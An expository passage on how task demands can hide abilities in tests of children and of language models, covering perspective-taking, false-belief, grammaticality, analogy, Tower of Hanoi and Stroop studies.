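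Questions about single objects become harder than pictures when children have to imagine the display turning while they stay where they are. This is good evidence that the questions don't simply give the answer away, because if they did, they should help here too. A child must still work out how the objects are arranged from another position, so the change largely preserves what the test measures. However, a question about the closest object is a weak test on its own, because a child can answer it just by comparing distances. Questions about left and right would be stricter, but Hughes points out that young children often don't know the words.

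Frick and colleagues kept the conflict but simplified much of the rest of the task. They tested 80 children, 16 in each year group from four to eight. The children saw photographs of a toy photographer taking a picture of one, two or four objects, and chose which of four pictures the photographer had taken. During practice with real objects, they could walk round and look over the photographer's shoulder. On six of the 18 test trials the photographer shared the child's view, and on the other 12 the photographer stood to the side or opposite.

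| Age | Average correct | Children scoring above chance (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 2 |
| 5 | 39% | 3 |
| 6 | 50% | 9 |
| 7 | 51% | 9 |
| 8 | 76% | 14 |

A child who always chose her own view would have scored 33%, so the averages for the youngest two groups are weak evidence of any Level 2 ability. But these children could use the pictures. Before the test, they had to pass three trials that required only Level 1 ability, in which each picture showed a different object and only one of the objects was in front of the camera. Of the 82 children who began the study, 80 got all three right.

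The errors also changed with age. Four-year-olds seemed to choose roughly at random when the correct view was not their own. With several objects, egocentric errors became more common at five and then declined. A five-year-old who keeps choosing her own view may therefore be more advanced than a four-year-old who guesses, although Piaget treated the egocentric error as the mark of the earliest stage.

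Whether the conflict between the two positions is a task demand depends on what the researcher wants to measure. It is an obstacle if the researcher is testing whether children know that things look different from elsewhere. Frick and colleagues wanted to study how children coordinate several viewpoints in one space, so for them coping with the conflict is part of the ability.

### From what people see to what they believe

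The false-belief task, which researchers now also give to language models, raises the same problem. Most three-year-olds fail it by saying a character will look for an object where it is now, although she did not see anyone move it.

Rubio-Fernández and Geurts suspected that the standard procedure makes three-year-olds lose track of the character, because she disappears from the scene and the experimenter's questions draw attention to the object. In *How to Pass the False-Belief Task Before Your Fourth Birthday* (2013), they kept a toy girl in view with her back turned while the experimenter moved her bananas from one toy fridge to another. They then invited the child to take the girl and show what she would do next. In this version, 80% of three-year-olds passed, compared with 22.7% in a standard version.

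Guessing cannot easily explain a demand gap of 57 percentage points. Suppose only the 22.7% understood false beliefs, and the new version merely stopped the others from being drawn to the bananas, so they chose a fridge at random. Half of them would be right by luck, and the pass rate would be about 61%.

A child who knows nothing about beliefs might still pass the test by taking the girl back to the fridge she used before, out of habit. The obvious control is a version in which the girl watches the bananas move, so that going back to the old fridge is wrong. However, children may find this version suspiciously trivial, as they did in Schidelko and Rakoczy's experiment.

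### What infants look at

Other researchers removed the questions and recorded where children looked. In 2005, Onishi and Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a woman searched for an object somewhere other than where she had last seen it, as if this surprised them. In 2007, Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that before a person reached for an object, two-year-olds looked towards the place where she falsely believed it to be. Both results suggested that children understand false beliefs years before they can pass the standard task.

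But a simpler ability may be enough to pass an easier test. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that children could pass some of these tests by tracking only whether a person knows something and assuming that an ignorant person gets things wrong.

Many of the results were also hard to repeat. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, cites a review by Kulke and Rakoczy of 65 published and unpublished studies, in which failed and partial replications outnumbered successful ones. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) is especially informative because two of the original researchers took part. The team showed the original films to 160 two-year-olds. Only about half of the children looked to where the person was about to reach, even when they could predict this without considering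 her beliefs.

A test that cannot show whether children predict a simple action cannot show whether they understand false beliefs. In the formula for test scores, d is then close to s, so the result gives almost no information about c. The replication team therefore concluded only that the 2007 result could no longer serve as evidence that two-year-olds have the ability, and left open whether they do.

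In a much larger project to build a better test, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. They began with knowledge and ignorance, a simpler distinction than true and false belief. In their cartoon, a mouse runs through a forked tunnel and hides in a box at one exit, and a bear follows it. While the bear is out of sight in the tunnel for four seconds, viewers can look towards the exit where they expect it to appear. In the test scenes, the mouse switches boxes before the bear sets off, and the bear either watches the whole time or leaves and doesn't see where the mouse goes.

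Both toddlers and adults looked ahead to the correct exit in the cartoon's practice scenes, a condition the older films had not met. In the first test scene, adults spent about 58% of their looking time on the two exits on the mouse's side when the bear knew where the mouse was, and about 38% when it did not. Toddlers showed the opposite pattern, with about 56% when the bear knew and 66% when it did not.

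The researchers expected a different result from toddlers who understood what the bear knew. But toddlers who ignored the bear should have looked the same way in both conditions, and these toddlers did not. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether the result reflects a limit of competence or of performance. One reason for caution, given in the manuscript in Zimmer's dissertation, is that the mouse switched boxes, which gave toddlers more events to follow than a test of knowledge needs. The researchers had included the switch so that they could later reuse the scenes to test false beliefs. They proposed following a negative result with a simpler version, in which the mouse would hide only once while the bear either watched or did not.

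## Which features of a test hide an ability that a language model has?

Children failed the tests in the last two sections for reasons such as a pointless question or an unfamiliar kind of picture, and language models face task demands of their own. A model that has an ability may not show it if the test requires it to talk about language instead of using it, or to produce an answer instead of choosing one. It may also fail if it has no room to work through the problem before answering, or if the instructions are missing or unclear. These demands usually affect small models most, and a format that helps one model can hinder another.

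Millière and Rathkopf use the term auxiliary oversight for the assumption that a failed test always shows a lack of ability. They point out that a task demand trivial for people, such as counting letters, may seriously hinder a model.

In their account, a limit on how much computation a model may do before it answers can also hide an ability. So can interference inside the model, which rewording the test would not remove. Nanda and colleagues found an example of such interference in a small network they trained to do modular addition, the kind of sum in which 9 o'clock plus five hours is 2 o'clock. The network had developed a general method, but its memorised answers to old problems kept interfering on new ones until later training removed them.

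### Talking about language

Hu and Levy compared reading a model's probabilities directly with prompting it, using three Flan-T5 models and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. In one test, they compared the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" as the next word after "The archer released the". They then asked the models, in several wordings, which word was more likely to come next. In another test, the models had to prefer "Every child has studied" to "Every child have studied".

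The models generally did as well or better when Hu and Levy read the probabilities directly than when they prompted the models for answers. The less a prompt resembled a plain sentence to continue, the less the model's answers agreed with its probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that failure on such prompts does not prove that a model hasn't learned a rule of the language.

### The dispute over grammatical judgments

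In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) prompted three OpenAI models to say whether sentences were grammatically correct. Half of the 80 sentences were ungrammatical, and each model judged each sentence ten times. The models were right 57% of the time, answered "yes" to three quarters of the questions and often changed their answer to the same sentence. One model, text-davinci-003, accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences but rejected only about one in six of the ungrammatical ones. Eighty people who answered the same question were far better at rejecting ungrammatical sentences.

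The models' habit of answering "yes" is like a child's habit of saying "same" in a conservation test. The ungrammatical sentences were control items that revealed the models' habit. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models could not recognise the limits of English grammar as people do.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the test also required a model to know what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and checked which of the two the model assigned a higher probability. On this test, text-davinci-003 and its predecessor, text-davinci-002, were right almost every time, except on sentences with one clause nested in the middle of another, on which the human participants had also scored below chance.

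Hu and colleagues also gave four models the exact instructions given to the human participants, which limited the answer to one of two letters. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants, while the two older models still performed near chance. The older models therefore distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in their probabilities but not in their answers.

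Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that this comparison applied different standards to people and models. They developed the point in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024). People had judged sentences one at a time, whereas a model passed if it ranked two sentences correctly. They argued that if probability reflects grammar, some probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Even the best cut-off classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003. Across 13 other models, the figures ranged from 55% to 61%. Leivada and colleagues suggested that the models might simply give higher probability to kinds of sentence that were common in their training text. They also pointed out that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4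 might have done well because the test sentences were already online.

A sentence's probability depends on more than grammar. It is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's successive words, so rare words lower it, and each additional word usually does too. A long correct sentence can easily be less probable than a short incorrect one. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) accept this in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, but explain why comparing two closely matched sentences can still reveal grammatical knowledge.

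In their account, a writer starts with a message and puts it into words, occasionally making an error. Let P(m) be the probability of the message, ε the chance of an error and K the number of different errors the writer could make. Then, approximately:

P(correct sentence) = P(m) · (1 − ε)

P(sentence with one error) = P(m) · ε · (1 − ε) / K

Dividing the first line by the second gives K/ε, which does not depend on the message. If ε = 0.02 and K = 20, a correct sentence is 1,000 times as probable as its faulty version. But when two sentences have different messages, the message can affect their probabilities more than the grammar does. If one message is 5,000 times as common as another, a faulty version of the common one is five times as probable as a correct version of the rare one. The early model GPT-2 assigned a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to "The moon emerge", probably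 because people seldom write about several moons.

No cut-off should therefore work well, even for a model that has learned the grammar. Hu, Wilcox and their colleagues tested their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Two English models gave the correct sentence a higher probability in about 80% of pairs, but their probabilities separated correct from incorrect sentences poorly when the sentences were not paired, even after adjustments for length and word frequency. The argument assumes that the two sentences in a pair express nearly the same message. They still differ by at least a word, and a model might give the more common word a higher probability regardless of grammar. A tester can control for this by making the more common word the wrong one in half of the pairs.

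The missing cut-off is thus weak evidence that the models lack grammatical knowledge. Leivada and colleagues have a stronger case about the comparison with people, who did not have the advantage of seeing the sentences in pairs. Success with pairs suggests that the older models had learned much of the grammar, but they could not reliably use it to judge a single sentence when asked.

### Producing an answer instead of choosing one

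A model can also assign a higher probability to the right answer than to a wrong one and still not write it. Hu and Frank compared writing an answer with choosing between answers, using puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The obvious answer is that the coat costs $3, but it costs $1.50.

| Format | What the researchers did | What counted as a pass |
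|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Gave the model the puzzle and compared the probabilities of the two answers | $1.50 was more probable than $3 |
| Producing | Gave the model the puzzle and let it write an answer | The model wrote $1.50 |

Choosing between given answers requires less precision than producing one. A model may assign $1.50 a higher probability than $3 but write neither, because a third continuation is more probable than both. But Hu and Frank cite a study by West and colleagues in which models were better at producing answers than at choosing them, possibly because the wrong options were especially plausible.

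Hu and Frank measured the demand gap in log odds wherever answers were simply right or wrong. The odds of a right answer are its probability divided by the probability of a wrong one, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Suppose a small model gets 70% of puzzles right when choosing and 40% when producing. Its demand gap is:

ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.847 − (−0.405) = 1.25

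Suppose a larger model scores 95% and 85%. The gap is 10 percentage points instead of 30, but in log odds it is 1.21, almost the same as before. With log odds, readers are less likely to mistake a gap that shrank because both scores are near 100% for a real reduction in the effect of the format.

### Which models suffer most?

Developmental psychologists expect extra demands to trouble younger children more than older ones. Hu and Frank asked whether the same holds for less capable language models. They tested 13 openly available models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. None had received further training to follow instructions.

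The experiment tested four abilities. The puzzles with tempting answers tested reflective reasoning, and a task of continuing patterns in grids of digits tested analogical reasoning. The models also had to predict the last word of a passage, and to prefer sentences like "Rachelle had bought that chair" to ungrammatical versions like "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

| Ability | Low-demand test | High-demand test | Did the gap shrink significantly with size? |
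|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Choose the next digits | Write the next digits | Yes |
| Reflective reasoning | Choose between two answers | Write the answer | No |
| Grammar | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Ask which sentence is more correct | Yes, narrowly |
| Word prediction | Read the probability of the word | Ask which word is most likely to come next | Yes |

Reflective reasoning did not fit the pattern as well, partly because larger models did not generally do better on it. They strongly preferred the tempting wrong answer. Small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but were much more likely to give an odd answer that was neither.

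The Pythia models, one of the five families in the study, were another exception because their gap between choosing and producing hardly changed with size. Neither the Pythia nor the OLMo models did appreciably better than chance when asked which sentence was grammatically correct. Hu and Frank suggest that the Pythia models may have behaved differently because they were trained on at most about a tenth as much text as the others.

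The researchers also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training. In both analogical reasoning and word prediction, the low-demand test revealed the ability earlier. In word prediction, the model's performance soon levelled off at a high value when they read the probability of the final word directly, but rose more gradually when they asked for the word. A researcher who only asked for the word would have dated the ability too late, as Piaget may have done with some of the children he tested.

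However, part of the gap between choosing and producing may come from lucky guesses, which are more likely to succeed in any format with few options. The smallest Pythia model had an infinite gap on these puzzles because it sometimes chose correctly but never wrote a correct answer. The grammar test is better evidence because a guess is equally likely to be right in both formats.

### When a question reveals more than probabilities

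More recent models often answer questions about language better than their probabilities would lead us to expect. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters on grammar, both by comparing probabilities and by asking the models. All of them did better than chance with both methods. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when the researchers compared probabilities, while those with 70 billion or more were more accurate when asked.

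However, the two methods often disagreed about individual sentences. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Song and colleagues also found no sign that a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a near-identical model, such as one that differed only in the random numbers at the start of its training. The answers reflect knowledge of English, but they are apparently not based on the model's own probabilities.

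These results complicate Hu and Frank's account. If asking a model a question tested the same knowledge as reading its probabilities and only added a demand, asking could never produce a better score. Either answering the question requires additional knowledge, or reading the probabilities adds its own demand.

In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) found evidence of such a demand by testing models on which word in a sentence should carry the stress. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a natural reply, while stressing "book" would be odd. Pasternak wrote 282 pairs of this kind, marking the stress with capitals, italics and other common devices, and tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. The models had between 600 million and 35 billion parameters.

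Every model did better than chance when Pasternak compared the probabilities of two sentences, one with good stress and one with bad. When he asked the models to choose between the sentences, the small models did worse, in line with earlier work, but the larger Gemma 4 models did much better. His explanation is that models rarely emphasise words unless the preceding text already does, so any sentence with a stressed word is improbable, which obscures the difference between good and bad stress. A question avoids this problem because the prompt already contains both stressed sentences.

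To test this explanation, Pasternak replaced the usual marks with random strings of symbols, which a model would be even less likely to write. Both methods became less accurate, but comparing probabilities lost proportionally more accuracy. It is therefore a low-demand method only when the test sentences resemble text the model would normally produce.

The wording of a question still matters. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested scalar inferences, such as inferring "not all" from "some". Asking models questions generally produced better results than measuring probabilities directly, but no wording was consistently the best across models. Some other abilities can't be tested with probabilities. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) points out that in "John called Bill because he", the probability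 of "he" is the same whichever man it refers to, so a researcher has to ask the model how it interprets the pronoun.

### Answering without room to work

A model performs a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal, who showed that the usual kind of language model cannot solve many problems that require a long sequence of steps if it must answer immediately. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model scored higher on difficult mathematics and science questions when they let it write more before answering.

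This alone does not show whether the additional computation or the written notes helped. Geiping and colleagues separated the two with an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing without writing anything. In one problem, someone putting glow sticks into jars needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more it favoured "glow sticks". It had received no hint and the question had not changed, so its first answer was a false negative. Limiting the repetitions would be a fair part of the test if the model had to answer instantly in use.

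### Missing or unclear instructions

A model may also give a sensible answer to a different question from the one the tester meant. In the question "Is this sentence grammatical?", "grammatical" could mean acceptable to ordinary speakers or correct by the rules in a linguist's textbook, and the two can differ. In Dentella and colleagues' experiment, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the researchers had classified as ungrammatical. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's judgments were close to those of ordinary people. When asked for the judgments that professional linguists would give, GPT-4o gave answers closer to the textbook ones. A tester who expected textbook answers without asking for them would have underestimated the model.

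Some tests give a model no instructions. Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences with nested clauses, such as "The dogs that the boy who likes the cats feeds are hungry". Here "feeds" has to agree with "boy", although "cats" is closer, and "are" has to agree with "dogs". People did better than the models. But as Millière and Rathkopf recount, Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences.

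Lampinen gave models a prompt with a few examples, to match some of the help that the people had received. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples more likely showed the models what kind of text to continue than taught them the grammar, because a few sentences are very little from which to learn how English verbs agree across nested clauses. Still, they may have taught the models something new, as brief training may have taught some of the children who at first failed conservation tests. Either way, the people had practised too, so the original comparison could not show that people had a better grasp of the grammar.

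### Comparing models with people

Lampinen's experiment follows the same principle as Firestone's proposals for "species-fair" comparisons. Firestone suggested three ways to prevent superficial differences from looking like differences in ability, drawing his examples from programs that label images.

One way to compare machines with people fairly is to give the machines human limitations. Tiny changes to a picture can make a program mistake a cat for a dog, although people notice nothing. People may miss the changes because a screen or the human eye loses the altered details before the brain can use them, so the program's mistake doesn't necessarily mean that it processes images very differently from us. Elsayed and colleagues therefore placed a simulated retina in front of several programs and looked for changes that would still fool them. These changes gave the cat doglike features that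 people could see, and people who saw the picture briefly tended to call it a dog.

Researchers can also give people the limitations of machines. Some programs label certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These programs have to pick from a fixed list of labels, while a person can usually say that the picture shows nothing in particular. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, they chose the same labels as the programs more often than chance would predict. The people didn't necessarily think they were looking at a crossword, so the program's answer may also have been only the best one available.

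The remaining proposal is to give people and machines different materials when the same materials would favour one of them. Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops suddenly once the piece shrinks past a critical size. The accuracy of computer programs declined gradually, but the researchers had selected the pieces to suit human vision. When Funke and colleagues selected pieces to suit a program, its accuracy also dropped suddenly.

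In the dispute over grammar, this last proposal could justify judging people by their answers and models by their probabilities, but only if both methods measure the same ability. That is doubtful, because Song and colleagues found low agreement between models' answers to questions and their probabilities. It is safer to give people and models the same pairs of sentences and ask which sentence in each pair is better, since people can make that choice too.

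The same text can place different demands on people and models. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* repeated an earlier comparison of reading comprehension and found that people did very well only when they could look back at the text while answering. When they could not, their scores fell within the range of the models' scores. The researchers took this as a sign that the earlier study had overestimated people. But a model can use the whole text while it answers, so preventing people from looking back may give them a memory test that the model does not face.

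Fair comparisons can also confirm that a difference is real. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge relations between shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Firestone could not attribute this failure to sharper human eyesight or to a restricted choice of labels, and concluded that those networks differed more deeply from people.

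## What happened when reported failures were tested again?

In three well-known disputes, researchers reported that language models failed a test, and critics replied that the test made demands unrelated to the ability being tested. New experiments then changed the disputed demand or tested newer models. Some failures disappeared, but others remained.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string of letters change and has to change another in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 did better overall on these problems than 57 university students. They concluded that the model had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

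Training text contains the alphabet in its usual order many times, so GPT-3 might have relied on its familiarity with that order. Hodel and West tested this in *Response* (2023) by shuffling the alphabet, and GPT-3 then did much worse than people on nearly every type of problem. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more systematically. They moved between two and twenty letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and always showed the solver the new order. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people were right 75% of the time, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the models' accuracy fell.

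In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu objected that a shuffled alphabet adds a task demand. They argued that the solver has to convert letters into positions, which requires counting, and that language models count badly. One of their problems puts the letters in the order xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse.

If q a h v becomes q a h m, what does k w b f become? With the ordinary alphabet, the same problem could read "a b c d becomes a b c f", and most people would see at once that the last letter has moved two places. With the shuffled alphabet, the solver first has to find v and m. They are the 16th and 18th letters, so the last letter has again moved two places. The last letter of k w b f is 7th in the shuffled alphabet and the 9th letter is t, so the answer is k w b t.

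Webb and colleagues gave such problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It often wrote code to look up the letters' positions without being told to. It solved 40 of 60 problems based on neighbouring letters and 30 of 60 based on letters two places apart. This was about as well as people did, whereas the same model without code did significantly worse.

One type of problem supports the counting explanation more directly. When GPT-4 had to extend a string with a letter two places further on, it got nine out of ten problems wrong. In those nine, it didn't use code to measure the gap and wrongly assumed that the next letter was the right one. It used code in the tenth and answered correctly.

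However, the researchers told plain GPT-4 to give only its answer, while the version that could run code usually reasoned step by step as well. Its improvement could therefore have come from the written reasoning. Testing a version that could reason at length but not run code would have helped to separate the two explanations.

Lewis and Mitchell also rejected the claim that these problems require counting. To find the letter after t in the alphabet above, a solver only has to understand what "next" means in the new alphabet, not know that t is the 9th letter. GPT-4 apparently did understand this. When Lewis and Mitchell asked it for the next letter, it was always right, and when they asked for the previous one, it was right 97% of the time even where letters had moved.

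This is a good reply for problems based on neighbouring letters, but it does not show that GPT-4 lacked the ability to reason by analogy. Naming one neighbour on request is easier than checking several letters, working out the rule and applying it to a new string before writing anything. GPT-4 may have needed room to write out these steps rather than help with counting.

The results of another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments are harder to explain by difficulty with counting. GPT-4 and people had to infer the missing entry in a grid of digits from the pattern. When the gap was always in the bottom right corner, GPT-4 scored 81% and people 72%. When the gap could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 48% while people scored 77%. GPT-4 still correctly identified where the gap was in all nine checks. A gap in the last position may be easier for a language model because it only has to continue the text.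 Webb and colleagues' experiment with code did not test this possibility because it used only letter strings.

Some of the wrong answers in the letter problems also followed a reasonable rule. In one problem, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the solver has to change h r q a j in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, which gives j r q a h. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives h a q r j. Webb and colleagues judged that 23 of the 50 errors GPT-4 made with code followed a valid alternative rule. GPT-4 failed all 20 problems in which it had to repair a sequence containing one wrong letter, but 16 of those answers fitted another rule.

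*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, November 2026) reported results for five newer models on Webb and colleagues' problems. Each model answered 600 problems of each kind.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
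| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models beat the 51.5% that people had scored on the harder set in the earlier study. The amount of reasoning still mattered, as GPT-5.4 solved 89% of the easier problems at its low reasoning setting instead of 99%.

The weaker models did worse on some types of problem than on others. On the harder set, Qwen3.8-27B repaired only 3% of the faulty sequences but averaged about 75% on the other five types. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer, so some answers marked wrong may again have followed another reasonable rule. They do not report whether the models could run code. Their results show that the best models can now solve problems with a shuffled alphabet, but not whether GPT-4 failed because of difficulty with counting.

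### Longer puzzles and "The Illusion of Thinking"

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out lengthy reasoning before it answers. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested several of them on puzzles of increasing size. They compared each one with an ordinary counterpart, for example DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On the largest puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues attributed this to a fundamental limitation.

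One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. It starts with a stack of disks on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The number of moves grows very quickly. Before the player can move the largest of n disks, all the others must be on the spare peg. Getting them there takes as many moves as a puzzle with n − 1 disks. The largest disk then takes one move, and putting the others back on top of it takes as many moves as before. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then:

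M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1

One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7 and four take 15. In general, n disks take M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

This growth creates two problems for a test that asks for every move. A model can write only a limited number of tokens, and one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. The table shows both effects for an imaginary model that uses ten tokens per move and has a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, whatever the size of the puzzle.

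| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

If this model were limited to 64,000 tokens, it would have room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one, which takes 8,191 moves. Its score would already have collapsed with fewer disks, even though it is equally good at choosing a move in every row. A sudden fall to zero therefore does not show that a model has stopped understanding the puzzle.

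*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by the model Claude Opus, made the objection about output length. It also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be together without their partner. Six or more pairs can't all cross in a boat that holds three people. A perfect reasoner would score zero on an unsolvable puzzle, so a model's zero doesn't measure its ability.

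Finally, the comment suggested accepting other forms of solution. When asked for a short program that would print all the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. This format removes the demands of fitting a long list within the output limit and writing it without a slip. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could reproduce the program from memory. A puzzle with altered rules, for which the textbook program gives wrong moves, would be a useful control.

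There was already some evidence that the models failed because they had trouble carrying out the solution. When Shojaee and colleagues put the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. If they had only lacked a strategy, the method should have helped them solve larger puzzles.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with changes that addressed the main objections. When they used only river-crossing puzzles that had a solution, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. They also let models work through the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that no single answer had to contain every move. The models still began to fail at around eight disks. Eight disks require only 255 moves, so a limit on output length is unlikely to explain the failures.

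The failure on large river-crossing puzzles came from the test, but the failure on the Tower of Hanoi was real, at least for models of 2025. Those models could not follow a simple procedure accurately for hundreds of steps. Many people who understand the puzzle would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves. Whether such a mistake counts against a model's reasoning depends on whether the ability being tested includes accurate execution. It should if the model will run long procedures unsupervised.

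### Naming colours in long lists

The Stroop task, which dates from the 1930s, tests whether people can hold back an automatic response. They see the names of colours printed in coloured ink, such as "BLUE" in red, and have to name the colour of the ink. Reading is so automatic that mismatched words slow people down, but they still make few mistakes.

*Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026) reported that language models failed the Stroop task as the list of words grew longer. The main experiments gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet images containing one to forty words. According to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*, GPT-4o named 91% of mismatched colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten, 22% in lists of twenty and 15% in lists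 of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 76% correctly with twenty words but only 24% with forty. People stay at around 95% even in tests that last up to an hour.

Lists that mixed matching and mismatched words were even harder. The journal's press release, *AI fails classic attention test*, reports near-zero accuracy on the mismatched words in these lists. This probably explains why Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, reports accuracy of only 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on forty-word lists.

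With a long list, the model has to see the colours, keep its place and write many answers in the right order, as well as ignore the words. Patel and colleagues included conditions that require the first three without any conflict between word and ink. The results come from the paper's abstract, which Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reprints, and from Patel's interview with Dolan.

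| Task | Can the model answer by reading the word? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Read the words | Yes | Near-perfect |
| Name the ink of matching words | Yes | Excellent |
| Name the ink of strings of Xs | No | Nearly perfect |
| Name the ink of mismatched words | No, reading gives the wrong colour | Collapsed in long lists |

The strings of Xs are the most important control. To name their colours, a model has to see the ink and keep its place in the list, just as it does with mismatched words. The models succeeded with the Xs, so poor colour vision or a general difficulty with long lists is unlikely to explain their errors on mismatched words. Shojaee and colleagues had no comparable control for the length of their puzzles.

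Identifying the test did not guarantee success either. In January 2025 the researchers showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet a list of ten mismatched words without instructions. It identified the Stroop task but named only seven of the ten colours correctly.

When the study appeared in 2026, critics complained that both models were out of date. The researchers had already run a smaller test in September 2025 with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found only slight improvements. But GPT-5 did the task perfectly when it used its "Thinking" mode to write and run code.

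Patel did not accept this as a pass. He told Dolan that code and step-by-step reasoning let a model avoid the conflict, much as a person could cheat by blurring her vision to avoid reading the words. His objection is reasonable if the test is meant to measure control over an automatic response, but the code is good enough for a user who just wants a list of ink colours.

The wording of the instruction may be another demand. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested several vision-language models on images of single colour words, most of them in ink that didn't match the word. One model named the ink colour correctly 31% of the time when told to ignore the written word, and 60% of the time when given a shorter instruction that didn't mention the word. Telling the model to ignore the word may have drawn more attention to it. Across models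 and instructions, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%.

The interference also appears when models receive the task as text, without an image. In *CogBattery* (2026), models' accuracy fell from 93% when word and colour matched to 56% when they did not, while people's fell only from 98% to 93%. When word and colour did not match, models answered with the word itself 38% of the time and people 4%. The models' drop in accuracy was 32 percentage points larger than people's overall, but only about 9 points larger among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, and just four of those nine clearly showed the difference.

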